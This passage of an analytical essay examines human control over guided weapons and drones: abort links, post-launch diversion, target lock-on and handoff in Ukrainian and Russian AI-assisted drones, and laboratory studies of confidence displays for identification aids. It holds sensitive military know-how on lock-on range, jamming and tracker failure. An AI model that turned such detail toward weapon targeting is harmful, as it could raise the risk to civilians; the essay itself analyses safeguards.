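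An abort link also gives an enemy something to attack. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a hypothetical case for lawyers, one state hacks into a missile network and redirects two of its opponent's missiles. For aborts before release, a Joint Chiefs manual describes a simple form of authentication. The pilot gives the controller a challenge code, and the controller looks up the matching reply and keeps it secret until it is needed to abort the attack. Under the same manual, anyone can and should call an abort when they think it necessary. A designer has to protect the link against false commands without slowing genuine ones.

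### Strikes called off, and a warning that came too late

On 9 September 2015 a coalition drone attacked an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi in Syria. According to the US Defense Department's account in the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*, a motorcycle approached after the crew had released the weapon, and they steered the weapon into an empty field nearby. TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact After They See Civilians* (2014) describes Israeli military footage that appears to show the same tactic in Gaza. Both accounts are good evidence that diversion can work, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because the militaries that carried out the strikes chose which cases to publish.

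CNN reported that the CIA urgently warned the military of civilians, possibly including children, at the target of the August 2021 Kabul strike that killed Zemerai Ahmadi and nine others. The warning came too late. Newser's summary of the report places it seconds before impact, with the Hellfire already in flight. CNN's account rests on three anonymous sources, according to SOFREP's *The CIA Warned the Military...*, and the CIA and Central Command did not comment.

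If that account is right, a working abort function would probably not have been enough. On the table's figures, if a warning from another agency takes five seconds to reach the crew, it has to be sent in the first two seconds of a 14-second flight. The crew would also have needed somewhere to divert the missile in a crowded city, where the Joint Chiefs advise caution about diverting at all. A direct channel to the crew from every analyst watching the video might have saved a few seconds, but getting the warning to the crew before launch would have helped far more.

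Public accounts describe individual cases but give no rates. Calculating a useful rate would require knowing how many launches were followed by someone seeing a reason to stop, how many of those led to an attempt, and how many attempts succeeded. Militaries may hold such records, since Just Security reports that US forces and their partners used "shift cold" in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. For now, the best available guide is the Joint Chiefs' judgment that post-launch abort is a last resort. They tell staff not to present it to decision-makers as a viable way to reduce civilian harm. This warning matters because a commander who expects to be able to divert a missile may approve a riskier strike.

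Even a working control helps only if someone uses it in time. On the *Gettysburg*, no one gave a cease-fire order. Whether the same problem occurred in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 is still disputed.

### What manufacturers' claims establish

For loitering munitions, most of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell them. AeroVironment (2022) advertises a "patented wave-off and recommit capability" for its Switchblade 300. The advertisement and the patents are decent evidence that the company designed a command to break off a dive and worked out how the aircraft would respond. They don't establish how late an operator can usefully abort with the munition that soldiers carry, or how the command performs under jamming. A patent covers many versions, and the company may have built only some of them.

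Bode and Watts are similarly cautious, writing that a Harop operator can "in principle" wave off an attack and concluding that gaps in public data fundamentally limit what outsiders can know about human control of these weapons. Definitions are also inconclusive. In Sõnaveeb, an Estonian language database, the English text of the entry for *ground loitering munition* includes "the ability to abandon an attack", while the Estonian text means only that the weapon may be able to do so.

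Recent announcements change little. AeroVironment's *AV Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition System Achieves Pivotal Milestone* (2025) reports launching the larger Switchblade from an MQ-9A drone and promotes control by satellite. Satellite control lets an operator stop a more distant weapon, but at the speed in the table, each extra second of delay means the operator must abort 40 m farther from the target. AeroVironment's *AV Receives $186M US Army Delivery Order* (2026) covers newer versions of both Switchblades and calls the company's munitions "combat-proven". That phrase describes the weapons as a whole, so it does not show that operators have waved one off in combat.

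It is harder to establish whether the cheapest munitions let operators call off an attack, because public sources from 2025 and 2026 contain no comparative tests. The operator of an ordinary FPV drone can pull up for as long as the video and control links last. A fibre-optic cable can preserve that option until impact. With a model that finishes its attack after losing the radio link, the operator loses the option once jamming begins, unless the designers programmed the drone to turn back. Recall is a separate problem, because a drone is dangerous to land if the operator can't make its fuze safe. An operator who calls off an attack by such a drone with little battery left still has to find somewhere empty to crash it.

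## Choosing a target and handing it to the weapon's own guidance

When a drone can finish an attack without its radio link, the operator's last chance to judge the target may come at lock-on, when the weapon's own sensor begins to follow a chosen target. Guidance then passes from the operator to the weapon, a step called handoff. After handoff, the attack depends on what the operator knew at that moment, how the operator designated the target (told the weapon what to hit), and what the software does when it starts to lose sight of the target.

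### Coordinates, laser spots and boxes on a screen

An operator who types coordinates designates a place rather than an object. A typing error of just one unit in the third decimal place of the latitude moves the designated point by 111 m.

A laser designator marks the target with pulses of invisible light, coded so that the weapon ignores other lasers. Someone has to hold the spot on the target until impact, which keeps a person in control for longer. But the beam widens with distance, and one that spreads by 0.3 milliradians makes a spot 1.5 m wide at 5 km. If half of that spot falls past the edge of a car, the weapon may home on the wall behind it.

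The operator designates a patch of the video picture by drawing a box or placing a cursor on it. The software follows whatever looks most like that patch, so the weapon can chase a moving target that it would miss if guided only by coordinates. Simple tracking software has no information about what the patch shows, so it can follow a tractor as well as a tank.

Some tools convert one kind of designation into another. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a Ukrainian add-on that marks whatever is at the centre of a drone's view as a target on a digital map. Nobody has to type anything, but an error of one degree in the camera's measured angle puts the mark about 52 m off at a range of 3 km.

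The timing of lock-on matters as much as the method. With lock-on before launch, the weapon's sensor is following the target before the weapon leaves its launcher. The operator can check what the sensor is following and look again, losing only time. With lock-on after launch, the weapon flies towards the area first and locks on later. The operator may then choose the target over a video link, with a closer view but nearer to impact, and has to do so within seconds and before the link fails. Some weapons select the target themselves after launch, so the operator approves an area and a type of target without seeing the object that the weapon will hit.

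### The battery change near Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, a US B-52 bomber supporting American and Afghan forces north of Kandahar dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb that killed three American soldiers and five Afghan allies. Pentagon officials confirmed the aircraft, the bomb and the deaths at a briefing that day, summarised in *Defense Department Report, December 5*, but gave no cause.

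The following March, the press reported an explanation from an unnamed defence official. According to the report quoted in *friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002), an Air Force controller on the ground had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost. He then changed the receiver's battery, not realising that it would restart showing its own position, and passed those coordinates to the bomber. US Central Command had not publicly explained the error when the report appeared, so the official record confirms the strike but not the battery change.

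StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) reports that minutes earlier the controller had calculated the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets. The Air Force wanted decimal degrees, so he calculated it again. A latitude of 31°45′36″ equals 31.76°, but that is hard to see at a glance. If both services had used one format, the second set of coordinates should have matched the first, and the change in them after the battery was replaced would have stood out.

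Officials blamed training, and better training might have helped, but the receiver also displayed the user's position and the target's as the same kind of number. A label reading "your position" would have distinguished them. A stronger safeguard is for the device to warn the user if the target is within, say, 500 m of the person sending the coordinates. That warning would have caught this error, but not a one-digit mistake that put the bomb on a village 2 km away. Plotting the coordinates on a map or photograph before release gives someone a chance to notice a mistake like that.

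### The last seconds of a drone strike

Most of the detail about video designation comes from Ukraine. C.J. Chivers's *In Ukraine, an Arsenal of Killer A.I. Drones Is Being Born in War Against Russia* (2025) gives an eyewitness account of a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other companies' FPV drones. The pilot flew an unarmed drone towards a black SUV less than a mile away and slid a square white cursor over it. A stabilised close-up of the car appeared in a corner of the screen. When the pilot selected "pixel lock", a red "ENGAGE" banner appeared, thin cross-hairs settled on the car and the drone dived by itself. The pilot took back control just before impact. Over half an hour, the driver's turns did not help the car evade the drone.

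This is a decent display for lock-on, since the close-up shows what lies under the cursor and the banner marks the change of control. But when the pilot turned the drone around, the cursor briefly offered a lock on the van he was sitting in. A distance check like the one for the GPS receiver could block such a lock, unless jamming had disabled the drone's own positioning.

In combat the link often fails partway. Chivers describes a strike near the village of Borysivka with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into some warehouses, and jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. The pilot and navigator compared the Bumblebee's picture with a digital map, agreed on a building and flipped a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down, carried on and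 exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any soldiers. As far as anyone could tell, the crew had chosen the right building, but after handoff the drone had no way to check whether the Russians were still inside.

The farther a drone is from its target when the operator locks on, the older the operator's judgment is at impact. Early Underdog modules worked over the last 400 m, and by summer 2025 the company had extended this to 2,000 m. At 31 metres a second, roughly the top speed Chivers gives for small multicopters, a drone covers those distances in 13 and 64 seconds, while a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 18 m and 90 m. The longer range lets a pilot hand over control before the drone reaches a jammer, but it gives people five times as long to walk into the blast area.

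A wide field of view also makes recognition harder. Under the Johnson criteria, which set pixel thresholds for judging video, recognising a car at 2,000 m requires a field of view no wider than about 12 degrees on an image 1,920 pixels wide. Through a 120-degree lens, the car would cover half a pixel. Enlarging that half-pixel in a close-up window adds no detail, so locking on at full range requires an optical zoom lens or a target the size of a building.

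### How a lock goes wrong

| What goes wrong | Measure meant to catch it | Does it work once the link has dropped? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator locks the wrong object | An outline and close-up of exactly what the software will follow | No. It has to work before handoff |
| The box drifts to a nearby object | A tracking-quality signal | Only if the drone acts on the signal itself |
| The target is out of sight and the software picks up another | A limit on reacquisition | Yes |
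| The scene changes after handoff | A prompt to confirm again | No |

Many trackers drift because they keep updating their stored picture of the target, which grows and turns in view as the drone approaches. If the software blends in 2% of the newest image with each frame, at 30 frames a second, the operator's original choice makes up 0.98^*n* of the stored picture after *n* frames, which is 30% after two seconds and 5% after five. If a little of the background gets into the box early on, the tracker can slide onto the background and still report an excellent match, because the stored picture now includes that background. A useful quality signal would also compare the new image with the one the operator approved, although this would cause some false warnings when the target looks different from closer up.

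The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a case from the war in which a Russian Lancet-3 munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, then diverted into a pile of debris. A Forbes analysis, summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, judged that Russia seemed to have solved the Lancet's lock-on problems and that about a third of attacks used the feature. Newer software may also keep a lock better. The Kyiv Independent reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, has worked on maintaining locks on vehicles driving through shadows and soldiers hiding among trees.

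When a target disappears behind trees, the area the software has to search grows quickly. A car that can travel at 15 metres a second may be anywhere within 15 m after one second and within 75 m after five, a 25-fold increase in area. If there is on average one similar vehicle for every 5,000 square metres, the chance that at least one other lies inside the search area is 13% after one second, 43% after two and 97% after five. The density is illustrative, but this growth in risk is a good reason for the drone to drop the lock after a second or two. Designers then have to decide whether it should continue or break off without a lock, as they do for a failed link.

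A changed scene is the hardest of the four to catch. The tracker may be working perfectly and following the right car when a bus pulls up alongside. Only someone watching can respond, so the prompt to confirm again has to come while the link still works, ideally just before the drone enters an area where the crew expects jamming. Once the link is lost, only rules programmed in advance can stop the attack, and none of the rules in the table would stop it because a bus had arrived.

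### Hit rates in Ukraine, and who counted them

Chivers reports that NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 of these modules by the end of 2025, and the founder of another company, X-Drone, said more than 30,000 weapons had its software. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing, medium-range ones. Interceptors use it too, and Varenikova (2026) reported dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since the previous November. Drones under full human control were still far more common at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds.

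The best-known performance figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives similar figures for The Fourth Law's module, which costs about $70. Other figures come from the manufacturers themselves, including the claim in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026) for software by the American company Shield AI.

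| Drone or module | Hit rate without | Hit rate with | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones in the CSIS study | 10–20% | 70–80% | Ukrainian officials and manufacturers |
| The Fourth Law's module | 20% | 80% | One brigade, preliminary data |
| Bumblebee | Not given | Over 70% | The maker's sales pamphlet |
| Munitions with Shield AI's software | Not given | 75% or higher | The company's president |

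None of these is an independent trial, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the people supplying the numbers make, buy or use the product. CSIS summarises the gain as "three to four times", although its ranges imply anything from 3.5 to eight times. Early tests were small. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, says that all of the first ten launches with The Fourth Law's module hit their targets, which is still consistent with a true hit rate of 69%.

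Soldiers' opinions are mixed. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. A captain in the Khartia Brigade, whose crew flew the Borysivka strike, told Chivers that such weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

The pilots and the makers could both be right. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 75% of drones in the last few hundred metres, and a skilled pilot hits 80% of the time when the link holds. The pilot's overall hit rate is then 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. Software that hits 80% of the time with or without a link would quadruple that rate without aiming any better than the pilot. I expect most of the reported gain comes from not needing the link, so it should be much smaller where there is little jamming.

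A hit rate also measures only whether the drone reached the object it had locked onto, not whether that object was the right one. Sometimes it does not measure even that, since CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" and not on a specific point. The pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) struck "what appeared to be" a Russian tank 20 km away and was sure he could not have done so without the guidance. If operators lock onto the wrong object in 5 of every 100 launches, raising the hit rate from 20% to 80% raises the number of wrong objects hit from one to four. The share of hits that are wrong stays at 5% only if operators choose targets as carefully as before.

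### Drones that select targets themselves

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone shaped like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that, according to Ukrainian officers and the forensic team, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. It was then to choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise.

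The evidence for this is fairly good. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, transmitted no radio signals, and carried Nvidia minicomputers. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the stored terrain images and the code for recognising targets. Nvidia confirmed the computer's model from photographs, but the photographs show two other drones, not the one that killed people, and the analysis of the code comes from one side in the war.

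The case is weaker evidence that such software picks the wrong targets. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building and missed its target. People had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have made that choice less dangerous to civilians.

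It may not be an isolated test. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said another AI-guided Russian drone, the V2U, attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Ukraine is also experimenting with systems that select targets independently. Meduza cites the country's former defence minister on tests in Crimea, with no reported deaths. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. X-Drone's founder told Chivers that pilots can abort attacks on targets its software selects. He also said drones that lose contact could hunt on their own, though Chivers could not tell whether any had done so.

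### Whether a decision at lock-on covers the strike

Supporters of lock-on see a clear distinction between these weapons and a Bumblebee, which attacks only what a person has designated. US policy similarly classifies a weapon that engages only operator-selected targets as semi-autonomous. One Bumblebee test pilot told Chivers that "we need to leave the final judgment to the human being", and Schmidt has said much the same. On this view, the software only carries out a person's decision, as a shell does after a gunner fires it. Some experts Kramer cites go further and argue that future weapons should be required to have AI, because a shell cannot identify what it is about to hit.

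Critics doubt that weapons will remain limited to targets a person has chosen. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign puts the moral limit at the autonomous selection of targets, so lock-on by a person falls within it. But Chivers points out that the technical step from a drone that selects an oil tank to one that selects a person is small. CSIS found that Ukrainian practice relies on the operator's ability to override the software, but the operator loses that ability when the link is lost, which is when the software is most useful.

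The comparison with a shell is only partly right, because a shell falls where the gunner aimed, whereas a tracker can follow a car somewhere the operator never looked. In 64 seconds, a car moving at 15 metres a second travels 960 m, far enough to leave an empty road and reach a market the operator never assessed. Limiting the lock to an area the operator has checked would help, if the drone can still determine its own position.

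How long a judgment stays good also depends on the place. If *h* is the chance per second of a change that would have made the operator stop, the chance of at least one such change in *t* seconds is

1 − e^(−*ht*).

For a gun dug into an empty field, *h* might be 0.1% per second, which gives a chance of about 1% over 13 seconds and 6% over 64 seconds. For a car in a town, *h* might be 1%, which gives about 12% and 47%. These rates are invented, but with similar ones, a decision made at lock-on is a fairly good basis for the strike on the gun and a poor one for the longer attack on the car.

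The choice of target also has to be the operator's own. Bumblebee's software puts bright green squares on soldiers, vehicles and bunkers, often before the pilot has spotted them, and *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) describes similar boxes in footage from Ukraine's Azov corps. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator needed"), a Ukrainian report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), quotes someone delighted that the AI can box a target from a kilometre away when the operator may not see it. This is useful for finding a camouflaged gun, but an operator who locks onto a green square without being able to see what is in it is only approving the software's judgment.

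## Laboratory tests of identification aids and confidence displays

An operator who can't see what is inside a green square that software has drawn on a drone's video has little basis for deciding how far to trust it. A confidence display is meant to help by showing how likely the software is to be right. Psychologists have tested identification aids and confidence displays on students, pilots and cadets. People usually respond to a stated level of confidence, but their decisions don't always improve.

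### Five ways to show uncertainty

The table shows five ways of telling an operator about a machine's uncertainty.

| Form | What the operator sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **General reliability statement** | "This aid is right 80% of the time" | The figure is the same for easy and hard targets |
| **Live percentage** | "Hostile 72%", updated as data arrive | The number may look more exact than it is |
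| **Coloured or graded symbol** | A symbol that shifts from yellow to red | 60% and 69% may look identical |
| **List of alternatives** | "Fighter 55%, airliner 40%, drone 5%" | It takes longer to read |
| **Silence below a threshold** | A label only at 90% or more | No label could mean 89% or 2% |

A list of alternatives gives the operator something specific to check, unlike a single percentage. If the display shows "airliner 40%" as well as "hostile 55%", the operator has a reason to look at the flight schedule.

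None of these forms shows every kind of uncertainty. In *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, Chung and Wark (2016) distinguish the accuracy of information from its age, completeness and source reliability. A track marked "hostile 72%" may also be ten seconds old, which the percentage usually doesn't reflect.

### Calibration and the firing threshold

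A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right. Testers can check this by collecting past calls with the same score and counting the correct ones. If an aid marked 200 tracks as 90% likely to be hostile, about 180 should have been hostile. If only 120 were, the aid is overconfident, because it was right only 60% of the time.

An aid can be well calibrated without being useful. If 5% of all tracks are hostile, an aid that gives every track a 5% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator distinguish hostile tracks from the rest.

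Calibration can also disappear when an aid moves to a new place. Suppose that half the tracks in the test data were hostile. A calibrated score of 90% then means that the evidence is nine times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one. If only 5% of aircraft are hostile where the crew is deployed, the same evidence gives odds of

9 × (5/95) = 0.47,

which is a probability of 32%. Unless someone adjusts the software for the new setting, the screen will still show 90%.

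The error matters because the score supplies *p*, the probability of hostility, in the decision to fire. If correct decisions cost nothing, firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, where *F* is the cost of a false alarm, and holding fire one of *pM*, where *M* is the cost of a miss. Comparing the two gives the same firing threshold as for the unknown aircraft near the airfield:

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

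If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. The next table applies this threshold to 100 tracks marked "hostile 90%", giving each miss a weight of 1 and each false alarm a weight of 4.

| | Calibrated score | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracks that are really hostile** | 90 | 60 |
| **Cost of firing at all 100** | 40 | 160 |
| **Cost of holding fire on all 100** | 90 | 60 |
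| **Better choice** | Fire | Hold fire |

An operator who applies the rule correctly to the overconfident score will attack 40 friendly or harmless targets instead of 10.

Real operators can often wait instead of choosing immediately between firing and holding fire. If a further check would settle the target's identity, it is the best choice when its expected loss is lower than that of either firing or holding fire. With the calibrated score, firing has an expected loss of 0.4 units per track, so a check with a loss of 0.2 units is better than firing immediately, even though the score is above the threshold.

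Some researchers have questioned whether calibration is the right goal. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier survey experiment in which presenting a model as more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. This could happen if people ignore good advice too often and inflated scores lead them to follow it more. The finding is a poor argument for inflating scores on a weapon, where total accuracy is the wrong measure because false alarms and misses rarely do equal harm.

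Users might instead learn to correct a bad score. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an online experiment that tested this by giving four groups standard, overconfident, underconfident or reversed scores. The participants did not know which pattern they had, and the pictures did not help them, so they could succeed only by working out the pattern from experience. Missile crews have far less chance to do that, because they have few real engagements and may not learn for months whether a label was right.

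### Following an aid that is wrong

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, while others had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The researchers measured misuse (relying on the aid too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). Misuse was more common than disuse whatever the aid's reliability, with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13 respectively.

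Despite those figures, operators can make more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. If students erred on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, then with the 90% aid they would make about 6 errors by following bad advice and 26 by rejecting good advice. With the 60% aid, they would make about 24 and 18, respectively. As an aid becomes more accurate, designers have to worry more about operators ignoring it, although an operator who follows bad advice even once could still shoot down an airliner.

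The timing of advice may also affect how people use it. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had people view simulated terrain from a drone through a virtual-reality headset and press a button to classify each object as a target or not. A coloured marker showed the AI's answer, red for a target and blue for a non-target, but not its confidence. Participants knew that the AI made mistakes and had 2.5 seconds for each object. The researchers analysed data from 17 participants.

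| | Fast, less accurate AI | Slower, more accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants' accuracy when the AI was right** | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| **Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 50.2% | 61.1% |

"Blind compliance", Baker and colleagues' term for the response to the fast AI, is too strong, since people who complied every time would have scored zero when the AI was wrong. The experiment changed speed and accuracy together, so it cannot fully separate their effects. Still, a less accurate aid ought to make people more wary, so speed is the likelier explanation for the lower score. It would make sense to let operators form a first impression before a label appears, if there is time.

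In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), participants identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice came with high or low confidence. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to over-rely on the algorithm and trusted it more appropriately.

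The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People who choose West Point differ from the public in other ways, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The result is mildly reassuring about future officers, but it does not establish how the same cadets would behave on a night shift in an operations room.

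Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also use the *Vincennes* as an example of the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The official inquiry supports a weaker claim. Aegis recorded civilian IFF replies and a steady climb, but it did not give the crew a plain "airliner" label that they could have rejected.

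### Reliability statements and live confidence

The simplest remedy is to tell operators how reliable the aid is in general, which can be a line in a training course. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with a simulated rifle-mounted aid and found that people who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more appropriately. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) moved the reliability information into the display and compared formats, including one that merged it with the identity signal. In principle, merging them helps because the operator cannot read the identity without also seeing how reliable it is.

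The best evidence for showing operators an aid's confidence as it changes comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its continually updated confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

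The participants were professionals doing a realistic task, and the comparison isolates what live confidence adds to a general statement. But part of the benefit came from pilots changing their response when the first one was wrong. A pilot can feel that the aircraft is still flying badly and try something else, while an operator who has fired at the wrong aircraft usually has at most a few seconds to undo it.

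*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) used a task closer to a weapon operator's. Forty-one students saw a simulated radar image for one second and then, in most trials, a message from a detection aid. The aid showed its confidence as a number on a coloured bar (75% in red, 50% in orange or 25% in yellow). In the other trials they had no aid. The scores were calibrated, so a target was present in 75%, 50% and 25% of the corresponding trials. The table gives the results for clear images, with 24 trials of each kind. The last column is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number of trials without a target.

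| Aid's confidence | Trials in which students reported a target | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 24 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 77% | 63% | 3.8 |
| **50%** | 52% | 40% | 4.8 |
| **25%** | 34% | 26% | 4.7 |
| **No aid** | Not given | 36% | 4.3 |

The rise in the false-alarm rate may be less serious than Spain and Bliss suggest. They treat it as a drawback of showing confidence, but at 75% only six trials had no target, so the high rate produced slightly fewer false alarms in total than the lower rates did (last column). Such a rise is partly to be expected when people use a calibrated score sensibly. Harmless objects that get a high score are still at risk, since the students "attacked" nearly two-thirds of them.

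The students also matched their answers to the score instead of always choosing the likelier answer. They reported a target in about 77% of the trials marked 75%. Based on the averages, they made about seven errors in those 24 trials, while answering "target" every time would have produced six. They saw each image for only a second, and what they saw helped less than they seem to have thought.

The aid's reputation also affected participants. One group read that the aid was advanced and the other that it was obsolete, although both received the same kind of advice. With poor images and a displayed confidence of 50%, the false-alarm rate was 68% in the group told the aid was advanced and 58% in the other group. A manufacturer's description of its product could therefore change how operators interpret the same confidence value.

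Confidence information can also fail to improve decisions even when people understand it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a study in which a displayed score helped people adjust their trust but was not enough to improve the joint decision. One likely reason is that a low score leaves the decision to a person who may find the same cases hard. If the aid is right 60% of the time on blurred images and the operator only 55%, an operator who disregards the aid will make more errors. A low score is much more useful when the operator can consult another source, such as a second sensor or a colleague with a better view.

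People seem to decide more slowly when an AI displays low confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, reports that low AI confidence reduced users' trust and agreement and lengthened their decisions. The added caution is useful if the target is a parked lorry, but the delay may lose a crew its only shot at an incoming missile.

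Designers also choose whether an aid describes the situation or recommends an action. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes another icing experiment, in which 27 pilots flew with no aid, with a display of the aircraft's status, or with a display that gave commands. Accurate information of either kind helped. When the information was wrong, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, and the drop was particularly large for commands. By analogy, a weapon display that shows "hostile, 70%" should be safer than one that shows "engage", because the operator still has to work out what to do and can catch a mistake while doing so.

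### Labels on a crowded map

An operator watching 40 tracks can't study a confidence score for each one, so the display format matters. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two designs on a tactical map that showed targets recognised by AI. One printed the probabilities in a label beside each target, and the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the details. The labels gave users better situation awareness and ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. However, the sample was small, and better situation awareness does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

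By contrast, Chung and Wark describe an older target-identification experiment in which people did worse with a graded symbol plus a written confidence level than with the symbol alone, perhaps because of information overload. The two findings are compatible, since a label helps when the display would otherwise hide the information but adds clutter when a symbol already shows it. A reasonable design would show a graded symbol on every track and the percentage only for the track the operator has selected, though neither experiment tested that combination.

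Chung and Wark also found that displays of uncertainty had improved decisions in relatively easy tasks but not in harder ones. They reported that users' preferences did not reliably predict which display worked best, so asking crews which display they like is a weak test of how well it works.

### False cues, missing cues and late positions

An aid that stays silent below a threshold will mark more harmless objects if the threshold is low and leave more real targets unmarked if it is high. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) compared these two errors in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. Software had placed icons over the tanks, as an augmented-reality headset might. For one group it sometimes left a tank unmarked, and for the other it sometimes marked a house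 as a tank. The software's reliability ranged from 25% to 100%.

Missing icons never made people worse at finding tanks than they were with no icons, because people made up for the gaps by searching longer. False icons did harm even when they were fairly rare. People missed more real tanks, even though every real tank had an icon, and clicked on more houses. As false icons became more common, people spent less time searching. People shown false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. False icons did more harm at greater distances.

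Both groups nevertheless gave the system similar trust ratings, so users may not notice that false cues are hurting them. Monfort and colleagues conclude that designers should limit how far soldiers can turn up the sensitivity of such systems. The comparison is flawed, however, because at 25% reliability the group with false icons had 9 real tanks to find and the other group had 36. People tend to overlook things that rarely appear, which may explain part of the gap.

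In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Canadian researchers Bryant and Smith (2011) tested two aids that mark friends instead of enemies. In a modified computer game, 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint and tried to shoot only enemies. They played once without an aid, once with an IFF device on the rifle that lit up blue for a friend, and once with a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. Both aids significantly increased correct shots and reduced shots at friends, with no significant difference between them.

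The simulated IFF never failed, so an unlit device always meant an enemy. The test therefore left out the main problem in the naval accidents, where a missing reply could also come from a friend. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* compared a rifle-mounted aid at 100% and 60% reliability and found that reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets participants engaged.

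In a second experiment, Bryant and Smith delayed the map by ten seconds. Volunteers still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends. Telling them about the delay made no detectable difference, even though they had already done one round with the delayed map, which should have made the warned round easier. Their errors fell again once the map was up to date.

A friendly soldier walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 m in ten seconds, so when the display lags by that long, the volunteer sees a figure with no blue dot on it, which suggests an enemy. A warning about the lag leaves the volunteer to work out where each dot should be now while deciding whether to shoot. The display could instead draw a circle around each dot that grows with the age of the data, to show that a figure inside it might still be a friend. Bryant and Smith note that real systems of the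 time typically lagged by several minutes, much longer than ten seconds.

They analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell friend from enemy (sensitivity) from how readily they shoot (bias). Sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

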